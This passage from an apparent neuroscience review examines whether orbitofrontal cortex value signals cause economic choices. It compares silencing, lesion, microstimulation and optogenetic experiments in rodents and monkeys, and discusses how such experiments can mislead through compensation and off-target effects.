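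In *Neural coding of choice and outcome are modulated by uncertainty* (2025), researchers used a drug that acts on an engineered receptor to inhibit OFC neurons in rats. The rats became less likely to repeat a rewarded choice and less accurate throughout learning. Every rat was tested with the drug first and with a harmless injection later, so practice could have produced some of the difference. Other rats were tested in the same order with a motor area inhibited instead, and they showed no drop in repeating rewarded choices, which makes practice a less likely explanation.

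### Updating and selecting in monkeys

Experiments on monkeys suggest that one part of the OFC helps to update values and another helps to use them. In *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, Murray, Moylan and colleagues (2015) trained five monkeys to choose between images that led to different foods. They then let the monkeys eat as much of one food as they wanted. After that, a monkey normally switches to images that lead to the other food.

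The researchers used a drug called THIP to silence either area 13 or area 11, which lies about 5 mm further forward. Silencing area 13 before the meal left the monkeys less able to change their choices afterwards, but silencing it after the meal, just before they chose, had no effect, as the paper's reviewers noted. Silencing area 11 impaired this ability only when done after the meal. The amygdala, which lies deeper in the brain, resembles area 13. Murray and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment in which silencing the amygdala disrupted later choices when done before the meal but not after it.

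Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded their offer value and chosen value cells in area 13. If monkeys can choose normally while area 13 is silenced, those cells may be more important for updating values than for comparing them. But choosing between a food the monkey has had enough of and one it still wants is easier than choosing between three drops of one juice and one drop of another, and monkeys might need area 13 for the finer comparison.

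Other evidence suggests that monkeys do need the OFC for close choices. In a 2019 experiment by Setogawa and colleagues, monkeys saw two options one after the other. Silencing the OFC with a drug made them slower to choose and more likely to take the less valuable option when the two were close in value. A shallower choice curve would produce the same pattern of errors.

Different projections from the OFC may also support different ways of updating values. Two macaques updated the values of items either by experiencing new rewards or by inferring the values from the rules of the task, and silencing the OFC with an engineered receptor impaired both abilities. Silencing only its projection to part of the caudate nucleus, in the striatum, impaired learning from experience, while silencing only its projection to the mediodorsal thalamus impaired inference. In Gore and colleagues' rats, silencing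 the equivalent projection to the thalamus had no effect on choices, perhaps because the juices were familiar and the rats didn't need to infer their values.

### Lesions that cut fibres and lesions that spare them

Older evidence comes from permanent damage, or lesions. Many lesions destroy neurons and also cut nerve fibres that pass through the area, connecting other regions. An excitotoxic lesion uses a chemical that kills neurons but spares these fibres.

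Miller and colleagues review studies in which people and macaques chose repeatedly between three options whose chances of reward changed over time. Those with OFC damage had trouble crediting a reward to the choice that had earned it, which is a failure of learning. Those with damage to the neighbouring vmPFC were worse at deciding. These results suggested that OFC supports learning and vmPFC supports choosing, but the lesions had also cut fibres passing through. When researchers later made excitotoxic lesions, which spare such fibres, across both areas in monkeys, neither ability suffered. Lesions of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, further to the side, did impair credit assignment.

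Some of the deficits attributed to OFC neurons may therefore have come from cut fibres, but devaluation deficits are harder to explain this way. *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task* (2009) reports that monkeys with orbital lesions were slow to shift their choices away from a food they had just eaten their fill of, while monkeys with ventrolateral prefrontal lesions behaved normally. Murray and colleagues produced a similar deficit with a drug that silences neurons without cutting fibres.

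Evidence from people is less precise, because disease and injury are rarely confined to one brain area. Kuwabara and colleagues cite studies linking OFC degeneration or dysfunction to abnormal decisions, and Gardner and colleagues cite changes in economic choices after medial OFC damage. Neither association shows whether the patients had lost the ability to compare values, the ability to update them, or something else.

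### Why do the rodent experiments disagree?

Silencing the OFC worsened choices in Gore and colleagues' rats and Kuwabara and colleagues' mice, but Gardner and colleagues' rats still chose normally, so species can't fully explain the conflicting results. The experiments also differed in the animals' experience and in how the researchers silenced the OFC.

| Experiment | Animals and area | Method of silencing | Goods the animals knew | Effect on familiar choices |
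|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues, 2018 | Rats, medial OFC | Halorhodopsin, which inhibits neurons under light | Six kinds of pellet | None detected |
| Gardner and colleagues, 2020 | Rats, lateral OFC | Halorhodopsin | Eight kinds of pellet | None detected |
| Kuwabara and colleagues | Mice, lateral orbital area | Exciting inhibitory neurons | Usually two juices | Lower steepness, erratic relative value |
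| Gore and colleagues | Rats, ventrolateral OFC | SwiChR++, a different light-sensitive protein | Two juices | Lower steepness, disrupted preferences |

Gardner and colleagues favour an explanation based on experience. Their rats had compared many pairs of pellets, while the mice had chosen between a single pair and had little practice at generalising across goods. But the mice had practised the full task for at least five days before the experiments began, and then completed about 15 sessions each. In the 2020 experiment, rats stopped needing the lateral OFC for a new pair after only two more days with it. If experience explains the difference, it would therefore have to be experience with many other pairs rather than familiarity with the pair being tested.

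Kuwabara and colleagues argue instead that the 2017 rat experiment may not have silenced the OFC well enough. Viruses infect neurons less reliably in rats than in mice, and exciting inhibitory neurons often silences an area more completely than halorhodopsin does. The rats also did the choice task first, so the virus had longer to take effect before the devaluation test, which did show a deficit.

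Later results address part of this criticism. Silencing the medial OFC had no effect on choices at any stage of an eight-week experiment. In the 2020 experiment, silencing the lateral OFC affected choices between a new pair at first but had no detectable effect later. If the virus was still gaining strength, we would expect the opposite order. However, a partly silenced OFC might be enough for a familiar comparison but not for a new one. The 2020 result therefore shows that the light affected the lateral OFC, but not that it silenced enough neurons to reveal a role in familiar choices.

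The existing experiments can't separate the effects of experience and method, because the animals that knew many goods were also the ones silenced with halorhodopsin. Training some rats on one pair of goods and others on many, then silencing both groups in the same way, would help to separate them. Silencing one hemisphere at a time in mice would be another useful test. Kuwabara and colleagues found that neurons in each hemisphere mostly represent the value of the offer on the same side. If the mice use those signals to choose, silencing the left orbitofrontal cortex should mainly affect how they treat offers on the left. This prediction is more specific than predicting that choices will become noisier.

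The type of choice may matter too. Miller and colleagues discuss a proposal that animals need the OFC to choose between different goods, such as two flavours, but not between different amounts or probabilities of one good. The only reward in their task was a fixed drop of water. In another experiment, rats chose between options that differed in amount and probability. Their OFC neurons carried no offer value signal, and silencing them changed how earlier trials influenced choices, but not how the offers did. The proposal can't explain why Gardner and colleagues' rats chose normally between flavours with the OFC silenced.

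Small differences in location within OFC could also have large effects. Panayi and Killcross (2018), in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, found that lesions of either the front or the back of the rat's lateral OFC disrupted responses to a cue whose food had lost its value, but only lesions of the back disrupted reversal learning, in which the animal must adjust when cues swap meanings. Comparisons between species are also uncertain because, as Miller and colleagues point out, rodent OFC may correspond partly to the primate ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, where damage impaired credit assignment in monkeys.

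Miller and colleagues also suggest that the OFC may help an animal revise its strategy in light of new information, and that this may happen at different times. In their task, the revision would come after an outcome and look like learning. After a meal that changes the value of a food, or when two goods appear together for the first time, it could come just before a choice and look like deliberation. This idea fits the results from Gardner and colleagues' rats well. It fits those from Kuwabara and colleagues' mice and Gore and colleagues' rats only if animals with long experience of the same two juices still revise their strategy on each trial. It would also have to explain why stimulating the OFC with a weak current shifts monkeys' choices towards an offer, as *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* reports.

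## What happens to choices when orbitofrontal cortex is stimulated?

Silencing the OFC mostly makes choices worse, but losing almost any part of a decision circuit could do that. Electrical stimulation allows a more specific prediction. If downstream neurons use the firing of offer value cells as a measure of value, extra spikes in the cells for juice A should raise the relative value (ρ).

### The model experiment in visual cortex

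In the best-known experiment of this kind, in 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome passed a weak current through an electrode in the motion area MT while monkeys judged which way a field of dots was moving. The current biased the judgements towards the preferred direction of neurons near the electrode. Three years later, Murasugi, Salzman and Newsome found that larger currents made the monkeys' answers less consistent.

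*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) explains both results by the layout of MT. Neurons that prefer the same direction lie together in narrow columns. A current of about 10 microamps (μA) excites neurons in one column, so the extra spikes all favour the same answer. At 40 μA or more, the current also reaches columns that prefer the opposite direction, and the motion signal becomes ambiguous. The weak current shifts the choice curve sideways, while the strong current makes it less steep.

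In the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), neurons that follow the value of apple juice lie among neurons that follow the value of grape juice rather than in separate columns, so an electrode excites both. If both offers gain the same amount of value, the choice between them shouldn't change. Some offer value cells also fire less as value rises, and exciting them partly cancels the effect of exciting the others. Cells that fire more as value rises outnumber them roughly three to one. If all the cells are equally sensitive, exciting every one by the same amount shifts the population's value signal half as far as it would if they all fired more for higher values.

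*Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (Ballesta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways around the problem. One is to show the two offers at different times. The other is to make the same increase in firing represent a larger increase in value for one juice than for the other.

### How range adaptation turns equal firing into unequal value

The second method relies on range adaptation. An extra spike from an offer value cell stands for more value when the range of values on offer is wider. For the cell in the earlier example, one extra spike per second stands for half a unit of value when the best offer is worth 5, and a whole unit when it is worth 10. Each cell adapts only to the range of values offered for its own juice.

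Suppose that stimulation raises the average firing of both groups of cells by δr, and that the cells' firing normally covers a range of Δr. If ΔVA and ΔVB are the ranges of value on offer for the two juices, the offers gain

δVA = (δr/Δr) ΔVA

δVB = (δr/Δr) ΔVB

Without stimulation, the monkey is indifferent when one drop of A is worth as much as ρ drops of B. With stimulation, both sides of this balance gain value, and the quantity of B has to change to restore it. If uB is the value of one drop of B, the change in relative value is

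δρ = (δVA − δVB)/uB = (δr/Δr)(ΔVA − ΔVB)/uB

Suppose the extra firing is 5% of the cells' range, and we measure value in drops of juice B, so that uB is 1. If juice A has a range of 4 units and juice B a range of 2, the offer of A gains 0.2 units and the offer of B gains 0.1, a net gain of 0.1 for A. A monkey that used to treat one drop of A as equal to two drops of B would now value these offers at 2.2 and 2.1, and would need 2.1 drops of B to be indifferent. With a choice steepness (η) of 2, it would choose one drop of A over two drops of B on 54% of trials instead of 50%.

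If the ranges are equal, the two gains cancel and choices shouldn't change. If juice B has the wider range, ρ should fall. The experimenters could predict the direction of the shift in every session, but not its size, because they didn't know how much firing the current added.

The calculation assumes that the effect of each spike on later neurons depends on the range of values on offer, as Rustichini and colleagues had concluded. If every spike counted for the same value regardless of range, the equal boosts would cancel out.

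### A weak current favours the juice with the wider range

Ballesta and colleagues tested the prediction in 97 sessions with two monkeys. Both offers appeared together and stayed on screen for a second. On about half of the trials, chosen at random, they passed a 50 μA current through one electrode in the OFC for that second. They chose the juices and amounts so that the two value ranges would usually differ.

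In each monkey, the relative value tended to shift towards the juice with the wider range. Across the 96 sessions left after the researchers excluded one outlier, the correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was at least 0.34. The effect is reliable, but a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation between sessions. We would expect some scatter even if the theory were exactly right, because the current won't add the same amount of firing in every session.

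The stimulation didn't systematically change steepness or make the monkeys break off more trials, but it did shorten their response times. Monkeys normally respond faster when the offer they choose is worth more, so faster responses would be expected if stimulation had raised the value of each chosen offer. Greater alertness could also speed up responses, but it wouldn't favour one juice according to its range.

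In the *Peer Review File* that accompanies the paper, one reviewer asked whether the monkeys might have been confused. If the current stopped them from evaluating either offer, they might have defaulted to the juice they chose most often in that session, which might also have been the juice with the wider range. The researchers found that range and choice frequency were indeed correlated, with a coefficient of at least 0.71. They then looked only at 31 sessions in which the monkeys had split their choices almost evenly, where range and choice frequency were unrelated. Range still correlated with the shift in ρ in these sessions, with a coefficient of at least 0.45, so defaulting to the most frequently chosen juice doesn't explain the effect.

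The researchers also ran 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions, keeping the juices and electrode position the same and changing only the amounts on offer. The shift in relative value usually followed the change in the ranges of those amounts (p = 0.007). This is the most convincing part of the experiment, because something peculiar to one juice or one spot in the OFC would have affected both sessions of a pair.

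Of the three groups of neurons in the OFC, only offer value cells should produce this bias when excited. Chosen juice cells don't adapt to the value range, and chosen value cells adapt to the larger of the two ranges whichever juice the monkey chooses, so exciting either group shouldn't favour the juice with the wider range. The bias is stronger evidence for the type of cell involved than for its location, because the bias would look the same if the current also excited range-adapting value cells in a connected region.

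Even so, these results come closer than silencing or recording to establishing the last of the five claims about a value signal, that changing the signal changes choice as predicted. They don't show that monkeys need the OFC to choose. A reviewer suggested that the OFC contributes to choices without being critical for them, citing lesion studies in which some kinds of learning from reward survived OFC damage. Gardner and colleagues' results in rats would fit this view if another circuit could take over while the OFC was silenced.

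### Strong current while one offer is on screen

The other experiment presented the offers one at a time. One juice appeared in the centre of the screen for half a second and, after a half-second gap, the other appeared in its place. The monkey then had to wait at least another second before it could respond. The researchers followed most first offers with a better second offer on some trials and a worse one on others, which discouraged the monkeys from deciding early. They stimulated during the first offer in some sessions and during the second in others.

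At 100 μA or more (usually 125 μA), stimulation biased choices against the offer on screen. Monkeys shifted towards the second offer when stimulated during the first (29 sessions), and towards the first when stimulated during the second (25 sessions). The relative value of the juices didn't change systematically, since each juice came first on about half of the trials. Stimulation during the second offer also made choices more variable (p = 0.0025), but stimulation during the first did not (p = 0.84).

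The researchers propose two mechanisms to explain why exciting value cells biases choices against an offer. In the first, each added unit of input raises a neuron's firing by less than the one before. If firing grows with the square root of input, for example, one more unit raises firing from 3 to 3.16 in a cell that already receives nine units, but from 1 to 1.41 in a cell that receives only one. Cells for the juice on screen are already active, so the current adds more to the firing of cells for the absent juice.

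In the second mechanism, called neural hijacking, a strong current triggers spikes that travel backwards along a neuron's output fibre and cancel the natural spikes coming the other way. The neuron's output then reflects the current instead of the offer. Suppose both juices are worth 4 and the current hijacks a tenth of the cells for each. The juice shown during stimulation keeps only 3.6 units of its real value, while the other juice, shown when the current is off, keeps all 4. The hijacked cells add the same false value to both juices, so the juice shown without the current is valued 0.4 higher.

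Both mechanisms assume that the brain adds up the value it registers for each juice across the two periods. A reviewer noticed that the first is also hard to reconcile with the range experiment, because the prediction about ranges assumes that the cells respond linearly to value. The researchers answered that strong currents may push neurons beyond their natural range, where the response flattens more sharply. They conceded that this is at best a partial explanation, since the cells' responses to value curve slightly the other way.

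Another reviewer objected that large currents often excite fibres passing through an area, which could disrupt other regions. Ballesta and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but they argued that the OFC was the more likely source of the extra variability because silencing it with light had also made mice's choices more variable.

The same reviewer thought the results counted against the idea that monkeys compare values in the OFC. If they did, the OFC would have to represent the first offer's value while the second was on screen. Stimulation during the second offer should then disturb both values and produce little or no bias, but the bias was at least as strong as with stimulation during the first offer. The researchers replied that the OFC may hold the two values in different forms. In their earlier recordings, offer value cells stopped signalling the first offer during the gap, but that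 offer's value changed the starting activity of chosen juice cells just before the second offer appeared. A current could therefore affect the two values unequally. This explanation allows for a comparison in the OFC but provides little evidence for one, and the researchers softened their claim before publication.

### Very weak current and the comparison of values

In 2022, Ballesta and colleagues tested this again with currents of only 5 to 15 μA, too weak to spread far beyond the electrode. Two monkeys performed the same sequential task, with stimulation during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. Stimulation reduced choice steepness during the second offer but not during the first. The relative value and the preference for one position in the sequence changed little in either case.

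Steepness could have fallen because the values became noisier, the comparison became noisier, or the current disrupted the movement that reports the choice. The researchers dismiss the last possibility because primate OFC has no known signals for space or movement and response times didn't change. The monkeys also made no more errors than usual and were no more likely to favour one side or repeat their last choice. The mice, by contrast, fell back on such habits when light silenced their OFC almost completely.

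The researchers then argue that the current did not change the values, partly because it caused no bias. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because noise in the values needn't favour either juice. If the current added random errors to the difference in value, and these were as large as the variability already present, a steepness of 2 would fall to 1.4 and ρ would not change.

The difference between the two offers is better evidence. Errors in the first value should impair a choice as much as errors in the second, but the comparison can begin only when the second offer appears. Stronger currents during the first offer biased choices, which suggests that the OFC's signal for that offer affects the decision. This counts against the possibility that noise in the OFC at that stage does no harm because the monkey uses another region's estimate of the first value. However, the two conditions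 came from separate sessions, and finding a significant effect during the second offer but not the first doesn't by itself establish a difference between them. The researchers ran extra sessions with the first offer to make a missed effect less likely.

If the interpretation is right, it counts against theories in which the chooser evaluates one option at a time. In one such theory, evidence builds up for whichever option has the chooser's attention. In another, a choice between two offers is a series of decisions to accept or reject a single offer. Under both theories, stimulation during either offer should affect choices. The researchers acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out comparisons elsewhere in the brain.

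### Different currents, different effects

The sequential task gave a different combination of effects at each level of current.

| Current | Shift towards the juice with the wider range | Bias against the offer on screen | More variable choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 μA | No | No | Yes, during the second offer |
| 25 μA | Weak | No | No |
| 50 μA | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 μA or more | No | Yes | Yes, during the second offer |

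The two kinds of bias at 50 μA can coexist. A wider range for juice A shifts choices towards A whichever juice comes first, while the bias against the offer on screen separates the choice curves for the two orders. The same current might override the normal activity of some cells and excite others, or it might excite them all but add less activity to those already active.

The middle column is the easiest to explain, because both proposed mechanisms get stronger as the current increases. The shift towards the wider range should also grow until the current begins to replace the cells' natural output, and it disappeared at 100 μA. The researchers had not planned to look for this shift when they collected the sequential-task data, so finding it there is a useful replication of the experiment with simultaneous offers.

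Variability rose at both the weakest and strongest currents but not in between, which is puzzling. Ballesta and colleagues speculate that very weak currents mainly excite inhibitory neurons, which are smaller and easier to activate. In some models of decision-making, stronger inhibition makes the comparison less accurate. Currents of 25 to 50 μA would also excite the larger neurons and restore the balance, while stronger currents would disrupt choices through hijacking or passing fibres. No recordings in these experiments confirmed which cells each current excited. A smaller increase in variability at 25 or 50 μA could also have escaped notice, because only 17 and 22 sessions, respectively, had stimulation during the second offer.

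### Stimulation timed to a brain rhythm

A current can also disturb the timing of neurons' firing without changing how much they fire. Knudsen and Wallis (2020), in *Closed-Loop Theta Stimulation in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Prevents Reward-Based Learning*, studied the theta rhythm, in which the OFC's field potential rises and falls four to eight times a second. Two monkeys learned how likely each of three new pictures was to bring a reward. The probabilities stayed steady, then drifted to new levels and settled again. During the drift, the rhythm's timing was more consistent from trial to trial, especially while the monkey fixed its gaze before the pictures appeared.

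The researchers used closed-loop stimulation, delivering pulses near the peaks of the rhythm. Normally, one monkey returned to its usual performance about four trials after the probabilities settled, and the other after about eight. Stimulation during the fixation period made this relearning much slower. The monkeys' choices also followed the pictures' values less closely, as we would expect if they were still relying on old values.

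Control experiments showed that the learning deficit depended on both the theta rhythm and when in the trial the pulses came. Pulses timed to theta had no effect on learning when they came late in the fixation period, during the choice or during the outcome. Pulses at random points in the rhythm had no effect either. Pulses timed to the faster beta rhythm didn't impair learning even though they delivered more current in total, so the deficit wasn't a general effect of electrical stimulation in the OFC.

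Knudsen and Wallis also recorded some neurons during stimulation. The neurons fired about as many spikes in the tenth of a second after a pulse as in the tenth before, but value explained less of the variation in their firing. A signal can therefore lose information about value without changing its average level. Stimulation disturbed both the rhythm and the value signal, so the experiment can't separate their contributions to the deficit.

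Stimulating the hippocampus, which is important for memory, slowed learning in the same way, although the researchers didn't repeat all of their controls there. Timing analysis suggested that the hippocampus supplies the OFC's theta rhythm during learning. The researchers suggest that the hippocampus builds a model of the task and the OFC uses it to predict rewards. This fits the evidence from silencing experiments that the OFC helps to revise values. But permanent OFC lesions don't impair performance on a similar task. The researchers suggest that animals with lesions have time to compensate by changing either their brain activity or their strategy.

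*Ultrasound modulation of macaque prefrontal cortex selectively alters credit assignment–related activity* (2021) used ultrasound, which can alter brain activity without an electrode, on area 47/12o, at the side of the OFC. The stimulation changed how monkeys linked rewards to the choices that had earned them. It didn't affect a signal in the nearby insula for how much reward the animal had recently received, regardless of what it chose. Like the theta experiment, this links the region to learning but doesn't test whether a value signal determines how much of one good an animal will trade for another.

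### Stimulation in people

Researchers can stimulate the human OFC directly in some people with epilepsy, using electrodes that surgeons have implanted. In *Mapping the Effects of Intracranial Electrical Stimulation of the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Pantis, Lyu and colleagues describe earlier findings as mixed and note that several have not been replicated. They count the ventromedial prefrontal region as part of the OFC, while other researchers treat it separately, so results from different patients may not concern the same tissue.

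Researchers have also used magnetic pulses from outside the head to target a network that includes lateral OFC. The pulses impaired people's behaviour when they had to infer that a cue would lead to a reward. This resembles the role in inference that experimenters have found for OFC in animals. But pulses aimed at a network can't isolate OFC neurons, let alone those whose activity varies with the value of one option.

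### Raising the value of one option in the caudate

Experimenters who can't separate neurons by location can still choose which option to pair with stimulation. Santacruz, Rich and colleagues did this in *Caudate Microstimulation Increases Value of Specific Choices* (2017), stimulating the caudate nucleus, the part of the striatum where other studies had reported value signals. Three monkeys learned the reward probabilities of coloured targets that appeared at random on the left or right. On some trials the monkey had to take a particular target, and the researchers stimulated the caudate for a second before the monkey moved. They always paired stimulation with the same colour, usually one with a lower chance of reward.

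When later free to choose, all three monkeys chose that colour more often than in sham stimulation sessions. The preference lasted for at least five free choices after a stimulated trial. It didn't depend on which side the target had been on, so the current hadn't simply strengthened a movement to the left or right.

The current could also have led the monkeys to choose the worse colour more often by making their choices more random. To check this, the researchers paired the current with the better colour in one monkey, and in another used the trials on which the stimulated colour happened to be the better one. The monkeys chose the worse colour less often when the current accompanied the better colour than when it accompanied the worse one. More random choices would have increased choices of the worse colour in both cases.

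A standard learning model could reproduce these results only by assuming that the monkeys chose more randomly when the current accompanied the worse colour and less randomly when it accompanied the better one. A model in which stimulation multiplied a term in the value update fitted better. In the one monkey with recordings, neurons that tracked the stimulated colour's value tended to fire more after the pairing, with a larger increase when the value was higher.

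This is the most specific effect on value in any of these stimulation experiments, because the researchers picked the option in advance and the monkeys came to favour it. But the current was off during the free choices, so the effect was on what the monkeys had learned. The experiment shows that stimulating the caudate can change a stored preference, without showing that the monkeys used the caudate's ongoing value signal to choose.

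The current itself might also have been rewarding, as it can be in several brain areas, including the OFC. Santacruz and colleagues think this unlikely, because in a similar task monkeys showed no preference between a reward alone and a reward with caudate stimulation. This is less of a concern for the 50 μA experiment in the OFC, where the current ran on random trials before the monkey responded, so it couldn't have rewarded choosing one juice more than the other.

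Other experiments in the striatum show that an effect on choice can easily be mistaken for an effect on value. *The caudate nucleus contributes causally to decisions that balance reward* (2020) reports stimulating the caudate while monkeys judged motion, with one answer earning more reward than the other. At one site, stimulation biased choices towards the side opposite the stimulated hemisphere by a similar amount whichever answer earned more. At other sites, the effect depended on the rewards.

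Nejime and colleagues stimulated 56 sites in the ventral striatum of two monkeys that had to accept or pass over a picture. The current made the monkeys more likely to accept at some sites and less likely at others, mainly when the picture had a medium value. A change in the picture's value would produce this pattern, but so would a bias towards or away from releasing the button. A bias that raises the probability of accepting a medium-value picture from 50% to 62% would raise it only from 98% to 99% for a picture the monkey already wants. So finding the effects mainly at medium values can't show whether the current changed the value or the bias.

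### Exciting chosen cells

Optogenetics can selectively excite neurons according to their type or connections, which an electrode can't do. In 2013, Christina Gremel and Rui Costa found that activating the OFC with light shifted rodents from habits towards goal-directed behaviour. Knudsen and Wallis cite this as a reason to consider stimulating the OFC as a treatment, but shifting between strategies is different from changing the value of a particular option.

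Amita, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Optogenetic manipulation of a value-coding pathway from the primate caudate tail*, selected neurons by where they send their signals. The tail of the caudate carries the long-term values of objects, learned from whether they were good or bad in the past. They used light to excite the ends of fibres from caudate-tail neurons in the substantia nigra pars reticulata, which helps control eye movements. This inhibited neurons there and made it easier for the monkeys to shift their gaze. Electrical stimulation of the caudate tail can also trigger eye movements, but stimulating only these fibres shows that this connection is enough to influence them.

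Stimulating a chosen connection doesn't separate the neurons that signal good objects from those that signal bad ones, and the speed of a glance doesn't measure how much an object is worth. In the juice task, the corresponding experiment is to excite the offer value cells for juice A but not those for juice B. If the monkey uses the firing of these cells as the value of juice A, ρ should rise even when the two juices have equal ranges. An electrode that excites both groups should have no effect in that case.

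## How can silencing and stimulation experiments mislead?

Silencing or stimulating a region can lead to two opposite errors. A region the animal normally relies on may look irrelevant because the animal can cope without it. Or a region may seem to supply the information behind a choice when the intervention has disturbed another region, a movement or the animal's alertness. Either error could help explain why silencing the OFC worsened familiar choices in some laboratories and had no effect in others. Some of the clearest examples come from outside the OFC, starting with two areas involved in judging motion.

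### Strong signals that monkeys could do without

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared the motion area MT with the parietal area LIP. Two macaques watched a patch of drifting stripes for about a second, judged its overall direction, and answered by looking at one of two targets. MT neurons responded to the motion itself. LIP firing gradually rose or fell as the motion continued, and changed faster when the motion was stronger, as expected of neurons that accumulate evidence.

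LIP activity also predicted the monkeys' answers better than MT activity did. Across repeats of identical stimuli, the mean choice probability (CP) was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the researchers counted MT spikes while the motion was on screen but LIP spikes during the 400 milliseconds just before the eye movement. By then, a monkey may already have been preparing its answer.

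The researchers then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons without blocking the fibres passing between them. Electrodes confirmed in every session that nearby neurons had stopped firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5% across six sessions. Their performance recovered when the researchers moved the patch to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons didn't cover, so drowsiness didn't explain the drop. Silencing LIP reduced sensitivity by only 3.7% across 21 sessions, which was not significant, and produced no detectable bias.

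The drug did affect behaviour in another task, where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets. Silencing LIP made them choose the target on the side opposite the silenced area about 9% less often. Katz and colleagues conclude that LIP's decision signals don't seem critical for judging motion, and may come from feedback or extensive training.

Researchers can look for feedback by checking whether a choice signal survives when local neurons stop firing. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) compares the choice probability of field potentials in MT and another visual area before and after silencing. Any remaining link with choice must depend on signals from elsewhere.

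### A bias that wears off

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that other parts of the brain had made up for the loss of LIP. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys, and followed the monkeys' choices from the first trials. Two monkeys judged motion, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

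In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys became less likely to choose the target on the side opposite the silenced area. This bias faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next.

The researchers illustrated how the bias faded with sessions that began with a significant bias. Selecting sessions this way exaggerates a decline, because some large initial biases are partly due to chance. But every monkey showed a bias in its first session, so chance can't explain the whole effect.

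Jeurissen and colleagues think the earlier experiment silenced too few of the relevant neurons, which would have made any bias weaker and quicker to fade. Katz and colleagues looked for fading within sessions and found none, even in 13 sessions when they tested the monkeys during the drug infusion. In six sessions, they also put both targets on the side opposite the silenced area to limit help from the other hemisphere, and again found no clear effect.

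The two experiments disagree less than they seem to, because neither found that silencing LIP consistently made monkeys worse at telling the two directions apart. Jeurissen and colleagues mainly found a bias, which a monkey could learn to cancel after losing rewards on one side, so the fading doesn't show that another region took over a computation from LIP. The lack of a consistent loss of sensitivity also doesn't show that LIP plays no part in weighing the evidence, because the other hemisphere's LIP was intact.

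Compensation can be even faster. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, found that suppressing a small part of MT with light changed monkeys' judgements and confidence only temporarily. Jeurissen and colleagues describe this as compensation within a single trial. Many OFC experiments switch the light on for randomly chosen trials, but this may therefore not always prevent compensation.

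### Backups, partial silencing and the wrong task

Sometimes another brain area can already do the silenced area's job before the experiment begins. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion and silencing techniques, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Destroying either area impairs eye movements only temporarily, but destroying both causes a lasting deficit. If another region can similarly back up the OFC's value signal, silencing that region and the OFC together should impair choices that survive silencing either one alone.

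Brain scans can help identify areas that may compensate for a silenced one. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes an experiment in which silencing LIP in one hemisphere made monkeys favour targets on the same side. When they chose a target on the opposite side, activity rose in several areas of both hemispheres, possibly because those areas were compensating.

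A few surviving neurons may also be enough to guide choices. Suppose each neuron's estimate of value contains a shared error with a variance of 1 and independent noise with a variance of 24. The average of 240 neurons then has an error variance of 1 + 24/240 = 1.1. Silencing 80% of them leaves 48 neurons and a variance of 1 + 24/48 = 1.5. If there is no other noise and later neurons adjust to the weaker input, the choice steepness (η) falls by only 14%, from 2.0 to about 1.7.

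How much tissue stops firing depends on the silencing method. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested several ways of silencing mouse cortex with light. Two light-driven ion pumps required roughly ten times as much laser power as the method of exciting inhibitory neurons to silence the cortex to a similar degree. This makes it more plausible that halorhodopsin, another light-driven pump, left part of the OFC active in the rats that chose normally, although Li and colleagues didn't test rats or the OFC.

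Exciting inhibitory neurons has the opposite drawback of silencing neurons well outside the light beam. Blue light fell to half its intensity within about 0.14 mm of the beam's centre, but silencing spread over roughly a millimetre because neurons outside the beam lost input from those inside it. In a mouse, an effect that seems to come from the OFC could therefore come partly from neighbouring areas. Neurons also fired more than usual after the light went off, and this rebound could affect behaviour.

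The task also matters. Katz and colleagues had put one of the answer targets, not the moving patch, in the part of the visual field that the silenced LIP neurons covered. They suggested that putting the patch there instead might reveal more about what LIP does. In a later experiment described by the University of Chicago, Yang Zhou and David Freedman had monkeys classify moving dots by looking at a green or a red spot. The researchers concluded that the parietal region they tested helps monkeys interpret what they see, perhaps more than it helps them plan their next action.

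Similar disagreements have arisen over auditory cortex. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) attributes difficulties in interpreting those results to differences in species, method, task and exact location, all of which also differ between the conflicting OFC experiments.

### When sudden silencing does more harm than permanent damage

Silencing an area can also impair a skill that doesn't depend on information from that area. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues showed this in rats and songbirds in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015). The rats had learned to press a lever twice, usually 0.7 seconds apart, using a precise sequence of paw movements. Silencing the motor cortex of five rats with muscimol severely disrupted the timing and the movements. Yet rats with permanent motor cortex damage performed normally when first tested,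 5 to 10 days after the damage.

In one rat, silencing a small part of the motor cortex impaired the skill, but destroying a much larger part had no effect when the rat next did the task ten days later. Practice can't explain the recovery, because the rat didn't do the task in between.

In zebra finches, an area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which controls the timing of song. When the researchers silenced Nif in five adult birds, the birds' songs became as variable and unstructured as those of young birds just starting to learn. When they destroyed Nif in five other birds, the birds resumed singing two days later and sang normally.

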